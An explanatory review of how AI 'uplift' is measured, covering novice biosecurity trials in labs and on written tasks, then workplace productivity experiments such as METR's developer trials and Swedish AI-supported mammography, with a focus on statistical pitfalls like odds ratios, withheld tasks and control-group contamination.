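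If AI made no difference, a gap at least as wide as three out of five against one out of five would still occur by chance about half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the control condition was the internet plus occasional expert advice, and that advice could have replaced some of what AI would have added.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like this should not aim for statistical power at all, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed records of how people use AI and where they go wrong. In an earlier version of the study, for instance, people repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Such records can help in designing safeguards and better tests, but a developer still needs an estimate of the size of the effect if its rules allow it to release a model only when uplift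 is below some level.

### Larger gains on a screen

The effects have been much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with AI could consult several models.

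The study's main finding is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues report success rates of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which gives a risk ratio of about 3.5 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points.

The gains varied across the problem sets. On a test of practical virology questions, the average score rose from 5% to 28%, above the 22% that experts scored with the internet but no AI. On a test about human pathogens, it rose from 10% to 41%, compared with 31% for experts. In molecular biology, experts still scored higher, with 33% compared with 25%.

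AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given participants the key scientific paper, so participants didn't have to find it. If so, adding a single document to the baseline removed the uplift. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, and some models refused to help, so the explanation remains uncertain.

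The study's design was weaker than Active Site's. The results for six of the eight problem sets came from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, with no random assignment. The other 47 worked on the longer problems, usually one each. Zhang and colleagues could detect AI use only on their own platform, although any secret use in the control group would have made the uplift look smaller. These weaknesses make the exact figure doubtful, but they don't easily explain an effect this large.

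The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found something similar when it asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AI multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7 (interval 2.8 to 7.9). It does not give the underlying success rates, and the same odds ratio can imply very different increases depending on the rate without AI. If 10% succeeded with the internet alone, the odds ratio implies 34% with AI, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% succeeded without AI, it implies 82%, or 1.6 times as many.

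### Why gains on paper exceed gains at the bench

Part of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 arises because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a risk ratio. Expressed as risk ratios, the results are about 3.5 for the computer study and 1.4 for the laboratory study. Their intervals overlap slightly, because the computer study's starts at about 2.4 and the laboratory study's ends at 2.6. Chance alone could just about explain the difference, but there are good reasons to think most of it is real.

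Safeguards probably do not explain it. The laboratory participants used models without safety classifiers, while those in the computer study faced whatever safeguards the models had. That difference should have favoured the laboratory group. (In any case, about 90% of the AI users in the computer study reported no difficulty with safeguards.)

Participants can raise their score on a written test by copying correct answers from a chatbot, even if they understand nothing, whereas in a lab they still have to carry out the procedure by hand. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, four-fifths of the AI users said they had used models to get direct answers to key questions. On most of the problem sets, the best model did better alone than novices did with its help. On the molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 49% and the novices scored 25%.

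Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as telling whether cells are healthy by looking at them and handling them without contaminating them. In the Active Site trial, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not.

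However, a lack of hand skills can't be the whole explanation. More than half of the internet group succeeded at the cell task, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Compared with the internet group, the AI group did worst at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces and materials. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

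Novices are also poorly equipped to notice such mistakes or to ask the question that would reveal them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Heavier use of AI did not clearly predict success at the cell task. AISI, by contrast, reports that novices in its laboratory studies who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows what AI caused, because the studies did not randomize how much each person used the models, and persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often.

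The length of the Active Site trial may also matter. The internet group had eight weeks to find information and could repeat every task, so they could eventually discover much of what a chatbot would have told them on the first day. This would fit the AI group's faster progress with the cell task and its lead at most intermediate steps. If this explanation is right, AI mainly saves time on such work, and a trial with a shorter deadline might find a larger uplift.

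Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Can students stand in for attackers?

Paid students standing in for attackers may not behave as real attackers would. An attacker might be more determined, work for longer than eight weeks and study at night, which the Active Site trial did not allow. Greater effort would probably raise success rates both with and without AI, but the gap between them could widen or narrow.

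Other differences have a more predictable effect. A committed attacker would probably learn to use AI better than someone with four hours of training, so the trial may understate how much AI would help them. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and models without safety classifiers, which an attacker might lack. An attacker could also ask experts or online forums for help under a pretext. If both groups in a trial could do that, human advice would replace some of the AI's advice, and the uplift might shrink.

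Righetti says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case. They found no sign that AI helped some participants, such as those with more experience of biology or AI, more than others. But they could check this only for the cell task, and with 153 people they could have detected only a large difference. The trial is best read as evidence about inexperienced people who use AI in an ordinary way.

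### Would experts gain more?

Some biosecurity researchers think the focus on novices is a mistake. People with training can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. On this view, a trial with novices would reveal the risk too late. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) likewise suggests that the size of the uplift may depend on expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

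The evidence for experts comes from written tasks, and no comparable trial of experts doing laboratory work seems to have been published. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists gained more from AI than students did, but neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference is weak evidence that AI helps experts more. Anthropic later reported that access to Claude Opus 4.5 made biologists with doctorates 1.97 times as successful at a written virology task. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available points with AI and 37% with the internet alone, although no plan was fully viable.

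A trial with experts would be harder to run. Experts are scarce and expensive, and their skills differ widely, so small groups could be unequal by chance. Researchers could instead have each expert do one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty without it, with half of them using AI first. This would compare each expert's performance with and without AI, without having them repeat a task they had already learned. Righetti adds that success is harder to define when experts attempt something new than when novices follow an established procedure.

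Novices are worth studying because there are far more of them than experts. The United States has hundreds of millions of people without a doctorate in biology and perhaps a few hundred thousand with one, so a small uplift to novices could affect many more potential attackers, although this doesn't show how much harm would follow. Applying the rules described earlier requires trials with both groups. OpenAI's threshold for known threats concerns novices, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns the work of world-leading specialists, about which a trial with undergraduates reveals very little.

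### One pathway among many

The Active Site trial covered only part of one route to harm. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. The virus used in the trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. An attacker could fail at any of the missing stages, with or without AI, so the 5.2% and 6.6% are not estimates of what share of novices could build a weapon.

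The trial could also have missed some uplift by omitting planning and finding suppliers, which are closer to the written tasks on which AI helps most. Righetti accepts that the trial directly tested only one threat, but he thinks it is informative about other threats, partly because models that score well on one kind of benchmark tend to score well on others. That argument is reasonable for what models know, but weaker for the practical skills of the people using them, which may differ a great deal between, say, growing cells and handling chemicals.

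### Where things stand in late 2026

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results were published in February 2026. Four frontier models came out during the trial. Participants could use two of them, but only from days 28 and 35 of the 39-day programme, so the results mostly describe models from the first half of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model gave more accurate advice than those models. In their main example, the older model recommends the wrong materials and method, while the newer one gets both right.

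This weakens any claim that the trial shows current models to be safe. If bad advice was one of the main obstacles in 2025, better advice could raise the uplift, but we won't know by how much until novices try to follow it. The control group's result is less outdated. Before 2025, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do with the internet alone. Later researchers can use the 6.6% as a realistic figure to calculate how many participants they need, though they would still have to recruit a new control group.

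No larger laboratory trial with novices appears to have been published since. AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of its laboratory results, but its blog posts through late October 2026 include no such trial. Developers have continued to publish tests of models working without people. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, because benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Such tasks could help benchmarks better predict how useful a model is in the laboratory, but a test without human participants cannot measure uplift.

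Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on every model. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using trials to find the points where AI helps, then testing new models on those points. Under both plans, a model may be on the market for months before anyone measures its effect on people. Righetti considers this tolerable only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do once it has published the model's weights.

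## How much do workplace studies say AI raises productivity?

Workplace researchers can study the people they want to know about in their ordinary jobs, whereas the biosecurity trials used students as stand-ins. Workplace results still range from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to programmers recording nearly three times as many code changes. Some of that spread is due to different tools and workers, and much of it is due to what the researchers chose to count.

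### Randomising tasks, people, teams or firms

The smallest unit a researcher can randomise in a controlled trial is the single task. Each worker does some tasks with AI and some without, so differences between workers largely cancel out and the trial can use few participants. But this design misses effects that develop slowly. A programmer who learns a trick from AI on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, when assigned a task without AI, and no team will reorganise its work around a tool that it may use only half the time.

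Randomising people lets those with AI get used to it. Such trials need far more participants because workers differ widely. Colleagues can also affect each other's results. If programmers with AI send twice as many changes to colleagues in the control group for checking, those colleagues have less time to write their own code, and AI appears to have raised output by more than it did.

Randomising whole teams keeps most of this spillover on one side of the comparison, at a price in precision. If N people work in teams of m, the trial is about as informative as one that randomised

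N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

people individually, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between teams. With teams of ten and ρ = 0.1, a trial of 1,000 people is worth about 530. With ρ = 0.3, it is worth 270.

Randomly assigning whole firms to use AI or go without it would capture all of its effects inside them, but few researchers can persuade firms to go without. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment that randomly selected some of 515 startups to learn how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The selected startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group. Because the control group could use AI too, the experiment measures the value of the information, not of AI itself. According to *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026), even randomising teams or offices is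 extraordinarily expensive, and the firms willing to do it tend to be large and rich, so smaller workplaces, where most people work, go unstudied.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR randomised tasks. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour.

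Each developer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and split any that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For the other jobs, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They recorded their screens, submitted the finished work for the project's usual review, made any corrections, and reported the total time.

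The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Across 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, S was +19%. The 95% interval, which METR (2026) gives in a later post, runs from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the coin had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the developers' own predictions, which the coin flip could not have influenced.

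The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers could tell long jobs from short ones reasonably well, since their predictions correlated with actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

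The extra time may have gone into working with the AI. Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, possibly because experts have little to gain from a tool that lacks information about the project's unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to establish any of these explanations.

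Some doubts remain about the 19% slowdown itself. The developers timed their own work and knew whether they were using AI. Tasks with AI allowed also produced 47% more lines of code per predicted hour, so some of the extra time may have gone into more thorough work. However, developers who said they had expanded their tasks showed less slowdown. The 16 developers were also experts on projects they knew intimately, so their results are a poor guide to how AI affects a newcomer on a new project. Becker and colleagues think AI might have helped such a developer a great deal even at the time of the study.

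METR's result applies to the AI tools available from February to June 2025, and METR no longer offers it as an estimate for current tools. Its follow-up with later tools suggested a speed-up, but developers who refused to work without AI distorted that estimate.

### The earlier company experiments

The best-known randomised evidence before METR's came from experiments with a simpler tool, an assistant that suggests how to complete a line or block of code. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed these experiments, which took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave a random subset of its programmers early access, and colleagues still without access served as the control group. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage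 points (a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%).

For comparison, METR's finding that tasks took 19% longer means that developers completed 16% fewer tasks per hour, with an interval from 2% to 28% fewer. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the studies differ in almost every other respect. The companies tested autocomplete on ordinary employees, while METR tested chatbots and coding agents on developers with long experience on their project. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers in the company experiments were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it, which fits the finding that experts gained least.

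The companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards. Cui and colleagues describe each of the three experiments as noisy. The experiments also measured output instead of the time taken on fixed jobs, and a programmer can complete more tasks by making each one smaller. Becker and colleagues raise this objection to earlier field experiments, which is why they had developers define each job before the coin flip.

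In a trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers the same complex assignment and found that those with AI finished about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide (*How much does AI impact development speed?*). Using the same assignment made the engineers' times comparable, but someone had to choose it, and a single assignment cannot represent the work an engineer does in a year.

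### What it took to double the pull requests

Most workplaces don't randomise who gets AI, so researchers must find a comparison in the company's records. The estimate cited earlier, that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, comes from a study by He and colleagues that used 28 months of data on 802 developers. They used difference-in-differences, with a comparison group that included 113 developers who never adopted AI.

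Developers produced only about 12% more pull requests when they began using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more, so a short trial would have found a much smaller effect. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but this doesn't show that heavy use causes large gains, because developers with a lot to ship will also use the tool a lot.

The size of the effect depends on the method. Two alternative calculations, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started using AI, give gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these estimates are too low because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. That may be right, but few developers were still working without AI by then, so we can't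 tell from the data how much of the rise would have happened without it.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target of doubling pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The study cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

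Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. If the factor of 1.46 is right, AI accounted for about 14 extra pull requests per developer that April, and each cost about $60 in AI use alone.

The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This may help explain why the company's results differ from those of METR's trial, where the projects were ten years old on average.

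### From code written to software released

A pull request is still a step away from something a customer can use. Studies also don't share a standard measure of output. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different productivity indicators across studies of coding assistants, while a single study typically used five. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages of production for the same kinds of developers, using records of more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

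The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never adopted it but had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a control group from the same year might have included people who used AI privately. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for autocomplete in 2022 and for agents that work alongside the programmer in 2025. The middle column is calculated with a simple model, explained below.

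| Stage | Autocomplete | Model for autocomplete | Agents alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | (starting point) | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 66% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The study's headline figures are a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. Both are sums, and no single group of developers showed the whole increase. The commit figure adds 36% from autocomplete, 109% from agents that work alongside the programmer and 34% from agents that work on their own. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted a tool in 2022, and the other two come from people who did so in 2025.

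The percentages are also averages across developers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. This matters because the least active developers gained most. Among the most active quarter, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and human effort, such as testing and review. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

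[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ is the weight of the incoming material, and σ measures how easily it can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 times as many commits, and the rest of the column is calculated the same way. Because σ is low, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%.

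The model fits the five results well, but a model with two adjustable numbers often would. AI tends to write verbose code, which may explain part of the first drop but cannot explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

People choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two products that contain no AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Busy periods might explain a small part of the rise after AI adoption, but hardly all of it. The method cannot exclude other changes from year to year. It also doesn't compare the 2025 adopters with a world without AI, because programmers in 2024 already had chatbots and autocomplete. Most developers had published no releases before adoption, so the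 row for releases excludes them. The data cover only public projects, which leaves out most commercial software.

In the app stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to find them.

### When the count and the value move apart

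Outside programming, too, a faster worker may produce better or worse work. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 128 employees of an industrial company. AI made them faster at all three tasks, which were packaging knowledge, creating something new and acquiring knowledge. It improved the quality of their work on the first two and lowered it on the third. Whether AI made them more productive at the third task depends on how much an employer would pay for accuracy.

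Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements either with another person or with an AI agent. The teams with AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker than the human teams, with better text but worse images. Because only humans count as workers in this figure, one person with an AI agent would show a 50% gain by making three-quarters as many advertisements as a team of two people.

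Measuring AI's contribution by how much people use it is even riskier, because usage can fall while sales rise. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Nearly a third of the queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. The company then halved the target, branch by branch, which let the researchers compare branches before and after the change. Queries fell by 30%, almost entirely because employees sent fewer useless ones, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

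### Trials of agents at work

Randomised evidence on AI agents in ordinary jobs is slow to appear. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that the Chinese company Alibaba ran in August 2024. In it, 302 customer service workers were randomly assigned to supervise an AI agent that answered suitable chats, while 345 colleagues answered all chats themselves. The supervisors still handled the unsuitable chats themselves, so researchers could also check whether supervising the agent affected the rest of their work.

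The experiment covered 680,676 chats but lasted only 17 days, and Alibaba gave the system to everyone the next day. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an earlier four-week test of an AI assistant on 5,940 newer employees, after which Alibaba also gave everyone the tool. Once everyone has the tool, researchers have no control group for measuring whether the effect grows over several months, as it did for the developers He and colleagues followed.

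Some newer experiments compare agents with one another. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, which researchers at Harvard Business School registered for February 2026, concerns different approaches to building agents at a large company. Such a comparison can help a manager choose between agents, but it does not show how much any of them raises productivity compared with working without one.

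### Breast screening still has a clean control group

Sweden's breast screening programme could offer a much better comparison. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray without AI, as was already standard. In the other group, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each X-ray and marked suspicious areas.

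The programme controlled which images the software processed, so women in the control group could not get an AI reading on their own. Their images were read by two radiologists without AI. That is the arrangement a health service would replace by adopting the software, so it is the right baseline for the decision. But if the same radiologists read images from both groups, anything they learned from the software could have improved their work in the control group and hidden part of the software's effect.

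Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do when they used AI, so the trial measured both their workload and the accuracy of screening.

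The choice of outcome matters even here. The same paper gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of only 0.21 that could easily be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers AI helped find would therefore probably not have been discovered within those two years. Finding them early may save lives, and the panel notes that most were small and invasive, which suggests a benefit. But some might never have caused harm, and only longer follow-up can show how many. Waiting for interval cancers alone delayed the results until more than three years after the last woman joined, and they describe software from 2021 and 2022.

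## What if the control group uses AI, or nobody will join it?

Few researchers can keep AI away from a control group the way the Swedish screening programme did. Participants can open a chatbot on their phones, and people who dislike working without AI can refuse to take part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how refusals undermined METR's attempt to repeat its early-2025 trial with newer tools.

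The second study began in August 2025 and again randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. For those ten, METR estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was −4% (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

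Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made such jobs less attractive to submit. A developer who valued their time at $100 an hour would have submitted the 20-hour job before the pay cut and withheld it afterwards.

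The tasks that developers did submit were also hard to measure. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were mostly long ones, the average time without AI would be too low, and AI would appear to save less time than it does. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they used AI agents, because they often worked on something unrelated while the agent was running. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking its work, the task could count as 10 minutes or 50.

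### How withheld tasks hide a speed-up

Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% on the other half, so that the true average saving is 30%. Developers withhold 60% of the tasks on which AI helps most. Out of every 100 tasks, the study then receives 50 with a saving of 10% and 20 with a saving of 50%, and it finds an average saving of

(50 × 10% + 20 × 50%) / 70 ≈ 21%.

Randomisation can't correct this form of selection, because the developers decide which tasks to submit before it happens. The 21% is correct for the 70 tasks in the study but too low for all 100 tasks in the developers' work. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only make the 21% estimate more precise.

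A researcher who knew that 30 of the 100 tasks were missing could at least say that the true average was between 15%, if AI saved no time on the missing tasks, and 45%, if AI reduced their time to zero. METR cannot calculate even this wide range with any confidence, because it knows roughly how many developers withheld tasks but says only that the withheld tasks seem to be a minority.

The size of the distortion also depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. In the early-2025 trial they badly misjudged AI's overall effect, so they might also withhold the wrong tasks. Using METR's published data, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The predictions therefore seem somewhat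 informative, but the evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger gap, and gave no uncertainty intervals.

TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raises the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. The 20% is a deliberately high estimate, not a best guess, and illustrates how far selection could shift the result. The savings on the missing work might still be larger than TFD assumed.

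### Correcting for a control group that uses AI

Contamination usually makes AI look less useful as well, but researchers can sometimes correct for it. Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task without AI, and using AI adds 10 percentage points. In the group with access, 80% of people use it, so the success rate is 40% + 0.8 × 10 = 48%. In the control group, 30% use AI against the rules, so the rate is 43%. The groups differ by only 5 points, half of AI's effect. The difference in use is 80% − 30% = 50 points, and

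effect of using AI = difference in results / difference in use = 5 / 0.5 = 10 points.

The 5 points are the effect of offering people access, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. The 10 points are the effect of using AI. The calculation is valid only if access was assigned at random and affected people's results only by changing whether they used AI. It also fails if some people use AI only when they are told not to, or if one person's AI use affects another person's result.

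The researchers must also measure AI use correctly. If they notice only two-thirds of the AI users in the control group, they will estimate the rate at 20% instead of 30%. They will then divide 5 by 0.6 and get 8.3 points, which is too low.

Even when all these conditions hold, the 10-point estimate applies only to the half of participants whose behaviour depended on their group. The 30% who would use AI whatever the rules raise both groups' results equally, so their gains cancel out when the results are subtracted. If they are enthusiasts who gain 20 points from AI, the trial will not detect that gain. The correction also doubles the width of the interval. To detect the 5-point gap, the trial would need roughly four times as many people as it would if everybody followed the rules.

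*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairly mild case of contamination. In the online experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. Some were randomly assigned an AI assistant in the same window, and 84% of them used it. To catch secret AI use in the control group, the researchers recorded who left the page and saved each answer once a minute. They then checked the answers of those who had left for emojis, pasted fragments of chatbot conversation and sudden jumps in word count, and suspected 13% of the control group of using AI.

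Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among the more educated. At both levels of education, the rate of AI use was about 70 percentage points apart between the AI group and the control group, so the correction would give effects of using it of roughly 1.8 and 1.2. Cruces and colleagues preferred to report the effect of access, which is more useful to an employer who can buy the tool but can't make everyone use it.

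The correction is unreliable when AI use barely differs between the groups. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of Claude Code. Of this group, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group, and 42% used it for analysis, compared with 35%. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Dividing 14% by the 9-point gap in data cleaning would imply that AI use raised the number of new projects by about 156%, which is hard to believe. Access probably also changed which AI tools people used and how much they used them, which a yes-or-no measure of use misses. The 14% is best read as the effect of free access to Claude Code in a profession that was already taking up AI.

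### When "internet only" includes AI

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people with experience of uplift studies. In July and August 2025, they interviewed the 16 who agreed, only one of whom worked for an AI company. One expert expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. Control participants with internet access can easily use a chatbot.

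Participants can also get AI help without looking for it, from AI answers in search results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a laboratory trial at Middlebury College in which students in the "AI-forbidden" group had Google open in a browser tab. Supervisors noted any use of AI tools, and students later reported in a survey which ones they had used. These checks should detect a student who opens ChatGPT, but a student who reads an AI summary at the top of a search page may not think of it as using AI.

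In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues tried to prevent unauthorized AI use by giving participants laptops and phones with firewalls that blocked email, messaging apps, known AI sites and the AI summaries in search results. The two groups worked in separate rooms. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. These precautions suit a laboratory that people visit for four hours a day, but an employer who imposed them for six months would change the job the trial was meant to study.

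Online experiments rely on weaker barriers. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the researchers asked participants to work in full-screen mode, blocked pasting in the group without AI, and checked whether people paused and corrected themselves as they typed. One person rarely paused or made corrections. The researchers couldn't tell whether the person was writing confidently or copying from a chatbot, so they paid the person and discarded the data. Excluding one person does little harm, but a rule that removes unusually fluent writers from only the control group would lower that group's average and make AI look better.

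Blocking AI tools does not stop spillover, such as tips from colleagues who use AI. If AI adds 10 points and the control group gains 3 points from such tips, the measured effect is 7 points. The correction for AI use can't recover the other 3, because nobody in the control group used AI. Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend randomising whole groups, large enough that most contact between people happens within them, though this reduces precision, as described earlier for teams. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested recruiting people who are unlikely to meet, or having the two groups come in at different times.

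### Changing models and visible treatments

Unannounced model updates also make the results of long trials harder to interpret. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time in the first half of a trial and 30% after an update. If work with and without AI is spread evenly over the period, the trial will show an average saving of about 20%, which is not accurate for either version. Researchers who know the date of the update can analyse the two halves separately, but each analysis then uses only half the data.

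If developers guaranteed a fixed model version for the length of a study, as the experts proposed, the treatment would be consistent, but few people might still be using that version by the time the results were published. The control condition would still vary, since search engines and other software would keep changing.

Participants also know whether they are using a chatbot, whereas a drug trial can use a placebo to hide who gets the drug, so their expectations of AI may affect how they work. In the Active Site trial, the internet group became more convinced between weeks 2 and 8 that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. People who feel they are missing a useful tool might give up sooner, which would exaggerate AI's benefit. However, both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so there is little sign that this happened.

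The danger may have been greater in METR's study. One developer compared coding without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone who feels that way may work slowly or half-heartedly when AI is forbidden. METR describes its estimates as probable lower bounds on AI's effect. This is correct only if the withheld tasks and missing developers distorted the results more than low morale did. That seems likely given how many developers withheld tasks, but the data aren't enough to confirm it.

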